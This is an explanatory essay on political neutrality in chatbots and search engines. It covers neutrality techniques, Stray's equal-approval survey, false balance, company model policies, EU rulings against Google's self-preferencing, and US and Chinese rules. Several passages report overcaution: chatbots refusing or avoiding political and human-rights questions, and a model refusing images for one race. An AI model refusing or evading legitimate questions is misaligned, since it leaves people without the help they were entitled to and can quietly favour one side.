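| Refusal | One answer | The chatbot declines to discuss the question | She gets no help |
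| Avoidance | One answer | It explains what a rent cap is, but not the case for or against | She may be confused, and the chosen facts may hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | One answer | It sets out all the reasonable views | The answer is long, and weak views may look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | One answer | It takes a side and labels the answer as one-sided | The answer may sway her despite the label |
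| Uniform neutrality | One system | It gives tenants and landlords the same answer | The answer may not fit her circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | One system | It supports caps if she does and opposes them if she doesn't | She hears only her own side |
| System transparency | One system | The developer publishes the system's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | All systems | She can ask several chatbots with different politics | Their answers may conflict, or she may ask only one |

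Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control they leave to the user. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control, while refusal fails on both usefulness and control. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and some depend on the topic. The researchers rate refusal as safe, for instance, but point out that it could stop members of a minority from learning their rights. Refusal can also produce a slant. If a chatbot refuses to write a poem mocking one party's leader but writes one mocking the other's, it favours the first party.

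Systems can break uniform neutrality by accident. On election day in 2024, people who typed "where can I vote for Harris" into Google got a panel for finding a polling place, but people who typed the same question about Trump did not. The two searches deserved the same help, whatever one thinks of the candidates. Google explained that Harris is also the name of a county in Texas, and fixed the problem.

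Uniform treatment is harder to apply when the cases differ. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a system asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express much the same sentiment as it would about Barack Obama. But if a court had convicted one mayor of taking bribes and another had a clean record, a chatbot that described both with equal warmth would mislead people about the first. It should describe both mayors by the same standard, so the descriptions will differ.

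Reflective neutrality, named after the way therapists repeat a patient's thought back to her without judging it, has the weakest claim to be neutral. A therapist does this to help the patient examine the thought, but a chatbot that tells a landlord rent caps are harmful gives him another reason not to examine his view. This approach amounts to deliberately tilting answers towards the user's own party, which is the tilt the Princeton researchers were looking for in ChatGPT's memory.

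Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels, to make systems more transparent. It would show a system's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and describe its training data and the people who developed and tested it. Each country and language would have its own label. Current tests of the same company's models disagree, so the contents would depend heavily on who chose the test. Even so, users would learn more from a label that listed several results than from a company's assurance that its chatbot is neutral.

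A developer can use a decision tree to combine the techniques, giving a factual answer to a question about polling places and a pluralist one to a question about abortion. Anyone can inspect such a tree. But Fisher and colleagues admit that it is hard to apply to questions like "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because someone must first decide whether the answer is a political opinion or a matter of fact.

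### Three kinds of pluralism

Most people who ask for a balanced answer want something like reasonable pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralist. Suppose 60% of a country supports the death penalty and 40% opposes it.

- Under Overton pluralism, every answer covers the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
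- Under steerable pluralism, the model argues from whichever viewpoint the user asks for.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the public's, so it supports the death penalty in about 60 of every 100 conversations and opposes it in the other 40.

Distributional pluralism is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll, but someone who asks only once gets a one-sided answer picked at random. Steerable pluralism suits a student preparing for a debate. However, it doesn't specify how the model should answer people who haven't asked for a viewpoint, and those answers matter most to the case for neutrality.

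Overton pluralism covers them, but it needs a limit on how many views to include. Stray and colleagues discuss a score, devised by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, that measures the share of acceptable perspectives an answer contains. The score can only improve as an answer adds more of them, so a list of fifteen positions on the death penalty would beat a clear account of the main four, even though few people would finish reading the list. Adding a view may also put off people who hold a different one.

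### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed settling such trade-offs by asking the people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, even if they would have written it differently. The idea comes from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which asks editors to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as an accurate account of their views. Stray calls the best answer by this standard the one with maximum equal approval.

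Stray and colleagues later expressed the definition mathematically. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be each side's average approval of the answer, from 0 to 1. Finding the neutral answer takes two steps.

1. Discard any answer that can be replaced with one that pleases one side more and the other side no less. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, on which raising one side's approval always means lowering the other's.
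2. From the frontier, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

If developers could try every wording, they would normally find exactly one point on the frontier where the two sides approve equally. In practice, they can test only a few answers and choose the one that comes closest to equal approval.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea in their survey of 7,434 Americans on 20 disputed issues. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts, ten for each issue, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on either side. Each question received eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT wrote the other three as instructed: one for the policy, one against it, and a balanced one that gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs.

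Participants stated their own position on four of the issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated each answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval across all 20 issues for five of the eight answers.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Does another answer please both sides at least as much, and one side more? |
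|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | No |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | No |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Written for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | No |
| Written for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | No |

The first step removes Grok's default response because replacing it with the balanced answer would raise approval by 0.08 on both sides. The second step selects the balanced answer from the remaining four because it has by far the smallest gap.

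Grok's gap is as small as the balanced answer's, but a small gap isn't enough for neutrality. The definition also requires that no available answer would serve both sides better, which rules out a chatbot that insults everyone and scores 0.10 with each side. Grok's average also hides differences between issues. Its responses pleased liberals more on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy, and these leanings largely cancelled out.

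Averages illustrate the method, but the researchers chose the best answer separately for each issue. The balanced answer was best on 12 of the 20 issues, GPT's and Gemini's default responses on three each, and Claude's on two. Grok's was never best and reached the frontier on only one issue, compared with 17 for the balanced answer. A fixed template of one paragraph for each side is therefore a good starting point, though a model's default response was better on eight issues.

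The choice of formula can matter when there are few answers to compare. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with conservatives and 0.70 with liberals, and another scores 0.74 and 0.62. The first is better if the goal is the smallest gap between the two sides (0.10 against 0.12), but the second is better if the goal is the highest score from the less satisfied side (0.62 against 0.60). Stray and colleagues tried both rules, and a third based on ratios, and found that the choice made little difference to their results.

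### What approval leaves out

When the answer included the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 points on moving money from the police to social services. Because the balanced answers gave each side the same space, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may see a paragraph defending it much as other people would see a paragraph defending murder.

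The size of the loss also depends on what researchers ask. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than answers from their own side. People can dislike an answer and still think it is fair. A company that trained its chatbot on approval ratings would therefore have more reason to abandon balance than one that used fairness ratings, even if both surveyed the same people.

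A more serious objection is that approval doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a user asks whether vaccines cause autism. An answer that says no and explains the evidence might score 0.90 with people who accept this and 0.15 with people who don't. An answer that calls the evidence mixed might score 0.50 with both groups. Neither answer scores higher with both groups, so both are on the frontier, and the definition would select the false one because its scores have no gap.

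Stray and colleagues limit their study to questions of value partly for this reason. They ask, for example, whether people favour a carbon tax rather than whether the climate is changing. They also expect the method to favour accuracy even where facts are in dispute, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. In the vaccine example, however, objections from people who accept the evidence lower the false answer's score with that group to 0.50 but do not rule it out. Stray and colleagues call the effect on accuracy a question for future work.

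People also won't object to a mistake that both sides share. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, people have on average estimated that foreign aid makes up a quarter or more of the federal budget, when the true share is about 1%. An answer about cutting foreign aid could repeat the wrong figure without losing approval from either side. Maximum equal approval is therefore best used to choose among answers that have already passed a fact-check.

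The evidence for the method is also entirely American. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and were younger than the public and mostly women. The researchers recruited slightly more conservatives than liberals to get enough of both. This imbalance matters little because they averaged approval within each side, but conservatives who volunteer to rate AI answers may be more tolerant of AI than conservatives in general.

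The method should work elsewhere if researchers ask the right people. Stray's example is Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought. A model's answer about who owns it has depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Testing an answer would mean surveying people in both countries. Even the best answer might get low approval. Decades of research on the "hostile media effect" show that committed people on both sides tend to see careful, balanced reporting as biased against them. Stray guesses that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win the approval of only 20% of people on each side.

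### The Holocaust denial page at the top of Google

In December 2016, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the *Guardian* that Google's first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page on the neo-Nazi website Stormfront that listed ten reasons why it didn't. Google at first replied that including hate sites in its results did not mean it endorsed them. Later that month it changed its ranking software to favour more credible pages. In 2017 it told its human assessors to flag pages like Stormfront's, and used a Holocaust denial page as an example.

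The page was relevant in the sense search engines had long measured, because it was about the subject and its wording closely matched the question. Historians rarely write pages asking whether the Holocaust happened, because they know it did, so people who deny it had supplied much of the text that matched the query. A search engine that ranks pages by matching words, without regard to truth, will tend to favour deniers on questions that only deniers treat as open.

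Someone who asks whether an event happened usually wants to know whether it did, and a false page doesn't help her find out. On that view, accuracy is part of what makes a page relevant to a factual question, so Google didn't let truth override relevance when it moved the Stormfront page down. A historian of neo-Nazism who searches for that page by title has a different purpose, and for her it should still come first.

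Either way, Google was not neutral between historians and deniers after the change, and it had no duty to be. None of the main reasons for neutrality applies here. Ranking museums first doesn't hide a slant from users who would object if they knew, and it doesn't treat one reasonable set of values as inferior to another.

### When balance misleads

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known study of it, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it.

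Not all of those articles were misleading when they appeared. In 1990, the United Nations' climate panel could not yet say whether human activity had caused the observed warming. By 2001, it had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Giving the two views equal space reflected an open question in 1989, but by 2002 it made a settled question look open. Maxwell Boykoff later found that this kind of balance had largely disappeared from American newspapers by the mid-2000s.

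Quoting one expert from each side may mislead readers even if they also see how many experts hold each view. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling the claims on which the panel was nearly unanimous from those on which it was divided.

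This matters for chatbots because two short paragraphs of equal length, one for each view, closely resemble Koehler's pair of comments. Adding a sentence about which view the evidence supports may help. The psychologists Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that telling readers how much experts agree reduced the effect of false balance on climate change. But Koehler's result suggests that a chatbot should also give less space to a view with little evidence, or describe that view without arguing for it.

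Participants in Stray and colleagues' survey gave balanced answers very low ratings in only 4% of cases, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. When they did criticise balanced answers, false balance was one of the complaints they made more often than about default responses. The questions were about values, so some of these complaints may show only that people think their own side is obviously right.

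### Who decides that a question is settled?

If accuracy limits neutrality, whoever decides which questions have accurate answers gains a lot of power. Public opinion is a poor way to decide, because large groups have believed false things about evolution and vaccines. Stray and colleagues' rule, which includes any view that enough people hold, can therefore include false ones.

Experts do better on facts, but they can be wrong, and companies can misread how sure they are. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when scientists and the American government were taking the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. The policy would have been unwise even if later evidence had ruled that possibility out, because experts didn't have enough evidence in February to justify removing the claim.

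A chatbot can avoid much of the difficulty by separating the parts of a question. The question of whether a country should tax carbon, for example, has at least three parts. Scientists have settled that carbon dioxide warms the planet, so the chatbot should say so. How much a particular tax would cut emissions is uncertain, so it should give the range of estimates. Whether the cut would be worth higher fuel bills for poor households depends on values, so it should present the strongest case for each side. Treating all three parts the same way would either mislead the user about the science or slant the answer on values.

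Stray and colleagues argue that facts and values are often tangled together, partly because people disagree about which sources to believe. Deciding that the evidence is strong enough also involves a judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. As Rudner argued, we need stronger evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. But a developer can usually distinguish a claim that nearly all specialists accept from one they are still arguing about, and can say which specialists it has relied on so that others can object.

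Stray suggests that the space given to a fringe belief should depend on context. A chatbot need not mention the flat-earth theory whenever someone asks about the shape of the planet. But if the user believes the earth is flat, Stray thinks the answer should include the best arguments for that view, because ignoring them would be disrespectful and the case for a round earth ought to win. This is sensible if the chatbot explains the arguments and why they fail. Leaving the question open out of politeness would be a mistake, since the user would get a less accurate answer because of what she already believed.

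Stray also warns that people could exploit any rule based on how many people hold a view. Someone who filled the web with pages supporting a fringe belief might make it look popular enough to be included in the answer. Groups that run networks of fake local newspapers already have the means to try this.

### Are human rights a side?

Saying that slavery is wrong takes a side on a question of value, but few people would want a chatbot to stay neutral on it, and the reasons for neutrality don't require it to. The argument from equal respect is meant to protect people who disagree about how to live. Extending it to the view that some people may own others would contradict equal respect. Patten draws a similar limit.

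Fisher and colleagues go further and treat neutrality techniques as unnecessary for universal rights in general. They wrote 48 questions based on the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and counted direct answers as the right response. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 64.6% of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, presented several views in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%.

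Some of Claude's caution may have been reasonable, because the Declaration covers more than slavery and torture. It also includes rights to medical care, trade union membership, asylum and paid holidays. Stray and colleagues list whether the American government should guarantee health coverage and whether people approve of unions as disputed issues. These issues overlap only partly with the Declaration, since a person can believe everyone has a right to medical care and still want charities or employers to provide it. But a chatbot that treated every policy connected with the Declaration as beyond dispute would take sides on much of ordinary politics.

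On some issues, both sides appeal to a right. Opponents of abortion cite the right to life, and supporters cite a woman's right to control her own body. A rule that defending rights doesn't count as taking sides gives no guidance here, because the two sides disagree about which right exists or should prevail.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Almost everyone accepts that genocide is wrong, so the argument about Gaza is about whether the word applies. Stray put that question to a small Llama model several times. One answer was that the war was not a genocide, another was that it might be, and a third gave arguments for both conclusions. All three are consistent with condemning genocide.

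The most defensible exception to neutrality is therefore narrow. A chatbot can say plainly that genocide, slavery and torture are wrong, because almost no government or major tradition now openly defends them and because staying neutral about them would undermine the equal respect that neutrality is meant to express. Where people accept a right but disagree about its scope, or about whether someone has violated it, the usual reasons for giving both sides still hold.

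### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes much the same distinctions. On factual questions, such as whether the earth is flat, the model should give most weight to the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, it should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality".

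The document largely rules out refusal and avoidance as routes to neutrality. It says refusing to discuss a polarising subject "is itself a form of agenda" because it supports the prevailing account. For example, OpenAI counts it as a failure if a model asked about Tiananmen Square changes the subject, or describes the square's cultural importance but leaves out the 1989 massacre.

Users can also ask for a one-sided case. If someone asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write one, though OpenAI's sample reply begins by noting that his policies killed millions. This is steerable pluralism, with a balanced answer as the default.

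The instruction that the model give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support" is hard to follow when acceptance and evidence conflict. Both favor a round earth, but if most people in a country believe something the evidence contradicts, that belief should get more space based on its acceptance and less based on the evidence. The separate rule on factual questions suggests that evidence should take priority, at least when the question is purely factual.

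OpenAI also allows companies that build on its models to override the default. In one of its examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model simply answers no when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It sets a stricter standard for ChatGPT itself, where customisation by third parties must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

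Anthropic relies less on worked examples. The January 2026 version of Claude's Constitution contrasts giving a model clear rules with cultivating its good judgement, and Anthropic mostly prefers judgement. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, but judgement should cope better with unforeseen questions, which come up often in politics.

Anthropic's article on its test of paired requests gives more specific aims. On its own platforms, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, be accurate and thorough on any topic, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in words that side would recognise and support, and should try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

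That last condition treats facts and values alike, which raises the question of whose consensus counts. Specialists agree about vaccines, but the public is divided. Most people in Sweden support same-sex marriage, while most people in Uganda oppose it. A chatbot used in both countries has to adopt one country's consensus, switch between them as Google Maps does with disputed borders, or treat the question as open everywhere. The last option is the most neutral between the two publics, though many people in each would call it false balance.

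A written policy also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's sample answer on raising taxes for the wealthy gives each side a paragraph and ends with the trade-offs, in almost exactly the same form as the balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study. Yet of the five models tested, GPT-5.4, released some months after that version of the policy, had the widest gap between liberal and conservative approval of its default responses. The researchers had turned off the model's reasoning and limited its answers to 150 words, so ChatGPT may behave differently. But when they asked the same model for a balanced answer under the same limits, it wrote the one that came out best.

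According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026, when it clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a user might ask why the government is hiding the link between vaccines and autism. A chatbot that answers the question as asked accepts the false claim that the link exists, even if it presents the government's motives evenly.

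## Laws and contracts that require neutrality

A policy such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* binds only the company that wrote it, and only until the company changes it. But a few duties of neutrality carry legal penalties. The oldest apply to search engines and protect competing businesses, while the US government enforces the newest, which apply to language models, through its contracts to buy software.

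### Foundem and Google's shopping boxes

In June 2006 Shivaun and Adam Raff, a British couple, launched a price-comparison website called Foundem. One of Google's automatic spam filters penalised the site and pushed it far down the results, according to the BBC's *'We took on Google and they were forced to pay out £2bn'*. The Raffs repeatedly asked Google to reconsider, expecting someone to correct an obvious mistake. Google would not discuss individual cases, but a spokesman told The Hindu that its systems are designed to provide "the most relevant and useful" results. In 2009 the Raffs complained to the European Commission and began to argue publicly for "search neutrality", the principle that search engines should rank results by relevance alone.

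No engine can fully meet that principle, for the reasons Phillips-Brown gives. Google's defence was also partly reasonable. A comparison site mostly lists goods that other sites sell, and someone who wants a kettle may prefer to go straight to a shop. But Google ran its own comparison service, and the defence fails if Google treated that service better than its rivals.

The European Commission decided in 2017 that Google had abused its dominant position in 13 European countries by favouring its own comparison results over competing services. Google displayed its own results prominently, in boxes with pictures and text. Competing services appeared as plain blue links, which, unlike the boxes, were prone to demotion by Google's algorithms. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*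 (2024).

Google appealed twice. In 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the fine but annulled one part of the decision, because the Commission hadn't proved that the practice could harm competition among general search engines. The Court of Justice dismissed the second appeal in September 2024, about 15 years after the Raffs complained. The court said that a dominant company doesn't always break competition law by favouring its own products. Google lost because of the characteristics of this market and the particular way it had treated its rivals.

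### A ban that needs no proof of harm

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that has applied to Google Search since March 2024, makes such cases easier to bring. It bars the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule and €430 million over its app store, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). These were Google's first penalties under the act and made it the third company penalised, after Apple and Meta, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

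PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a trade-press account of the 153-page decision, sets out the Commission's test. Google breaks the rule if all three of these conditions hold:

1. Google offers a distinct service within or beside its search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks.
3. Google gives its own service more prominence.

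Nine services met the test, including flight listings, maps, translation and a solitaire game. The Commission didn't have to show that anyone had suffered harm. Google can comply by giving rivals the same prominence or by removing its own services' advantage. The fine was about 0.13% of its parent company's annual turnover, far below the legal maximum of 10%. If Google still doesn't comply, it could face further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day.

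This rule requires neutrality between businesses, not between opinions. If Google ranked a landlords' association above a tenants' union for political reasons, the ranking would pass the Commission's test, because neither organisation competes with a Google service. The narrow scope also makes the rule enforceable, because an official can apply it without having a view on rent control.

The decision doesn't cover Google's AI summaries, but Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to them, and talks continue. PPC Land points out that the decision's reasoning could extend to them. The Commission treated Google's sports panel as a separate service partly because Google fills it mainly with licensed data instead of searching the open web, and AI products may also come to depend on licensed material. But even if the summaries treated every rival shop fairly, they could give a one-sided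 account of immigration.

### Two principles for language models

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, concerns opinions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs US agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first requirement is "truth-seeking". Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and make clear when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second is "ideological neutrality", which requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of such a dogma.

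Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A civil servant who asks for the case against a carbon tax can get a one-sided answer because she prompted it. A vendor can also build in a judgement if users can easily find out about it. The order lets vendors show this by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or the results of evaluations.

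The second principle is therefore partly a disclosure rule. A company breaks it by secretly instructing its model to oppose rent caps, but arguably meets the disclosure requirement if it displays the same instruction beside the chat window. An agency could still object that the model manipulates its answers. The order doesn't define how accessible a judgement has to be. A sentence on the screen would surely be enough, but a line in a hundred-page policy document might not be.

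The word "intentionally" also excludes much of the slant that researchers have measured. If a model leans left because of the balance of its training text, nobody chose that slant. An agency might still object under the truth-seeking principle if an answer got the facts wrong, but an answer can favour one side on a question of value without any factual mistake. Hidden instructions like those researchers reported finding in some of Grok's requests fit the prohibition much better, at least if they contained a political judgement.

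### What vendors have to disclose

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, 120 days to write detailed guidance. On 11 December 2025, its director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually called by its number, M-26-04.

The memo binds agencies directly and companies only through their contracts with agencies. It covers any language model an agency buys, including one inside another product. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems when practicable. It also excludes AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. Agencies should check whether free open-source models fit the principles but don't have to apply the full requirements to them.

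Agencies have to ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more information if it thinks the planned use requires it, as may well be the case for a chatbot that answers the public. It can request the system prompt, a list of the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

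These disclosures would reveal some sources of slant better than others. A system prompt is short and anyone can read it, but a summary of training is unlikely to show whether raters preferred one side's arguments about rent control, which the vendor itself may not know.

### How a breach can end a contract

The order and the memo together create a procedure for dealing with a model that breaks the rules.

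1. The agency writes the requirements into the contract and identifies them as material to the vendor's eligibility and payment.
2. A user's report or a test suggests that the model has violated a principle.
3. The vendor gets a reasonable period to correct the problem.
4. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor for decommissioning, meaning the cost of taking the system out of use.

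The requirements apply to new contracts. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend one. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date, so agencies would still have to buy only compliant models after the memo's detailed guidance lapsed.

Individual departments have written their own rules based on the memo. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) set a mandatory procurement policy for the whole department, including the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon reminded buyers in a memo of 20 October 2026 that compliance is compulsory, and gave them three templates. Buyers use one to choose how much disclosure a purchase needs, another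 to ask vendors for documents, and the third to write the contract. They can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so two vendors may agree to different versions of the same duty.

### What remains in the procurement clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its standard wording applies to many vendors. It published two drafts of an AI clause in 2026 before the final version took effect on 19 October. The final clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

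The "unbiased AI principles" have nearly disappeared from the GSA's AI contract clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause also no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still ask for documents and testing methods related to the principles, though the clause no longer lists them, and it can still test the model for "unsolicited ideological content".

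| Document | What it requires on ideology | What can happen to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No favouring of "ideological dogmas"; names DEI as one | Termination after a period to fix the problem, plus decommissioning costs |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same principle, without naming DEI | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
| First GSA draft, March 2026 | No favouring of dogmas; names DEI as one | Suspension, termination and reasonable decommissioning costs |
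| Second GSA draft, June 2026 | Compliance with "unbiased AI principles" | The same, but with a cap on costs that the contracting officer sets |
| Final GSA clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts at factual accuracy; tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the order |

Under the final clause, a vendor that loses a $2 million order for cause would owe at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs. The clause also requires vendors to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in the model's answers.

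The executive order remains in force despite the milder clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change but said GSA can do only so much while the order stands (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Pentagon issued its templates for enforcing the principles the day after the GSA clause took effect. A company that sells the same model to a civilian agency and to the army may therefore have to promise reasonable efforts in one contract and ideological neutrality in the other.

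### Naming one side's dogma

The administration justifies singling out DEI by arguing that it makes models less accurate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. The order adds that one model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, and that another answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

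The first two examples are real faults, because the pictures of historical figures were false and the refusals treated similar requests differently. But an agency could have rejected both models under a rule that required accuracy and equal treatment and didn't mention DEI. The third example is a bad answer to a moral question, and a rule against taking sides would have covered it.

Critics object that the order takes a side, since DEI is politically contested. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) quotes the chair of a congressional caucus for diversity, equity and inclusion, who calls these principles "rooted in the unfinished promises of our Constitution". If a later president kept the order's wording but replaced DEI with nationalism or free-market economics, few supporters of the present order would call that version neutral.

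The order's definition of DEI covers more than errors like the Vikings. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so a defender can't dismiss everything it covers as error rather than one side of a reasonable disagreement. Suppose an official asks a model why black Americans are more likely to die in childbirth. Some researchers attribute this partly to discrimination in hospitals, while others put more weight on income or existing illness. An accurate answer would mention all of these explanations, but a vendor worried about its contract might instruct its model to leave out discrimination. The rule against ideology would then have made the answer less complete.

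The budget office's memo repeats the second principle but omits the words "such as DEI". The omission makes the memo more even-handed but has little legal effect, because the memo implements an order that still contains those words.

### Terms that nobody has defined

Civil liberties groups and contractors both told GSA that its June draft was unworkable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups objected that the draft did not explain how developers should apply or measure terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" (EPIC, 2026). They also called the requirement technically infeasible and warned that an administration could use it to press developers into changing their models for political reasons.

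The draft's testing rules made the problem worse. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that GSA could test a model without notice, using its own benchmarks, and had to disclose them only if it took action against the vendor for bias. Different tests can give opposite results for the same company, as they did for OpenAI, so an agency that could pick its test after seeing the results could choose which vendor would fail.

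Contractors' main complaint was that many of them have limited control over the models they supply, because they resell or adapt models that other companies train. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes an industry coalition's objection that such firms can't "as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs other developers' models on its own platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia said that publishers of open models may have no relationship with the government and so can't accept its terms, which would shut their models out of federal work.

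These companies would benefit from lighter duties, but their complaint is partly right. A reseller can't change what a model learned in pretraining, and nobody can guarantee that a model will never give a slanted answer. But a reseller often controls the system prompt and the sources that a model searches, and those can shift political answers a great deal. It would be fair to hold each company responsible for the parts it controls. The budget office's memo is a step towards this because it lets agencies ask resellers what they have changed.

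The phrase "reasonable efforts" addresses the objection about guarantees, but ideological content is still hard to define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The word "unsolicited" helps a little because it allows a model to argue for one side on request. But vendors still can't tell from it whether an unprompted remark about the causes of climate change counts as science or ideology.

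### China's opposite rule, and Europe's duties

China regulates chatbots' content far more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, whoever buys them. Under the tests in a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore can't comply just by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

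China's rules require developers to take a side, that of core socialist values. Like the American order, they demand accuracy, oppose discrimination, and treat certain ideas as unacceptable, but the differences in reach and penalty matter more. A US developer that rejects the order loses federal customers but can still sell to everyone else, whereas a Chinese developer that rejects core socialist values can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. Both sets of rules can also affect the same model, since an American agency considering a model adapted for China can ask what its developer changed to satisfy the Chinese government.

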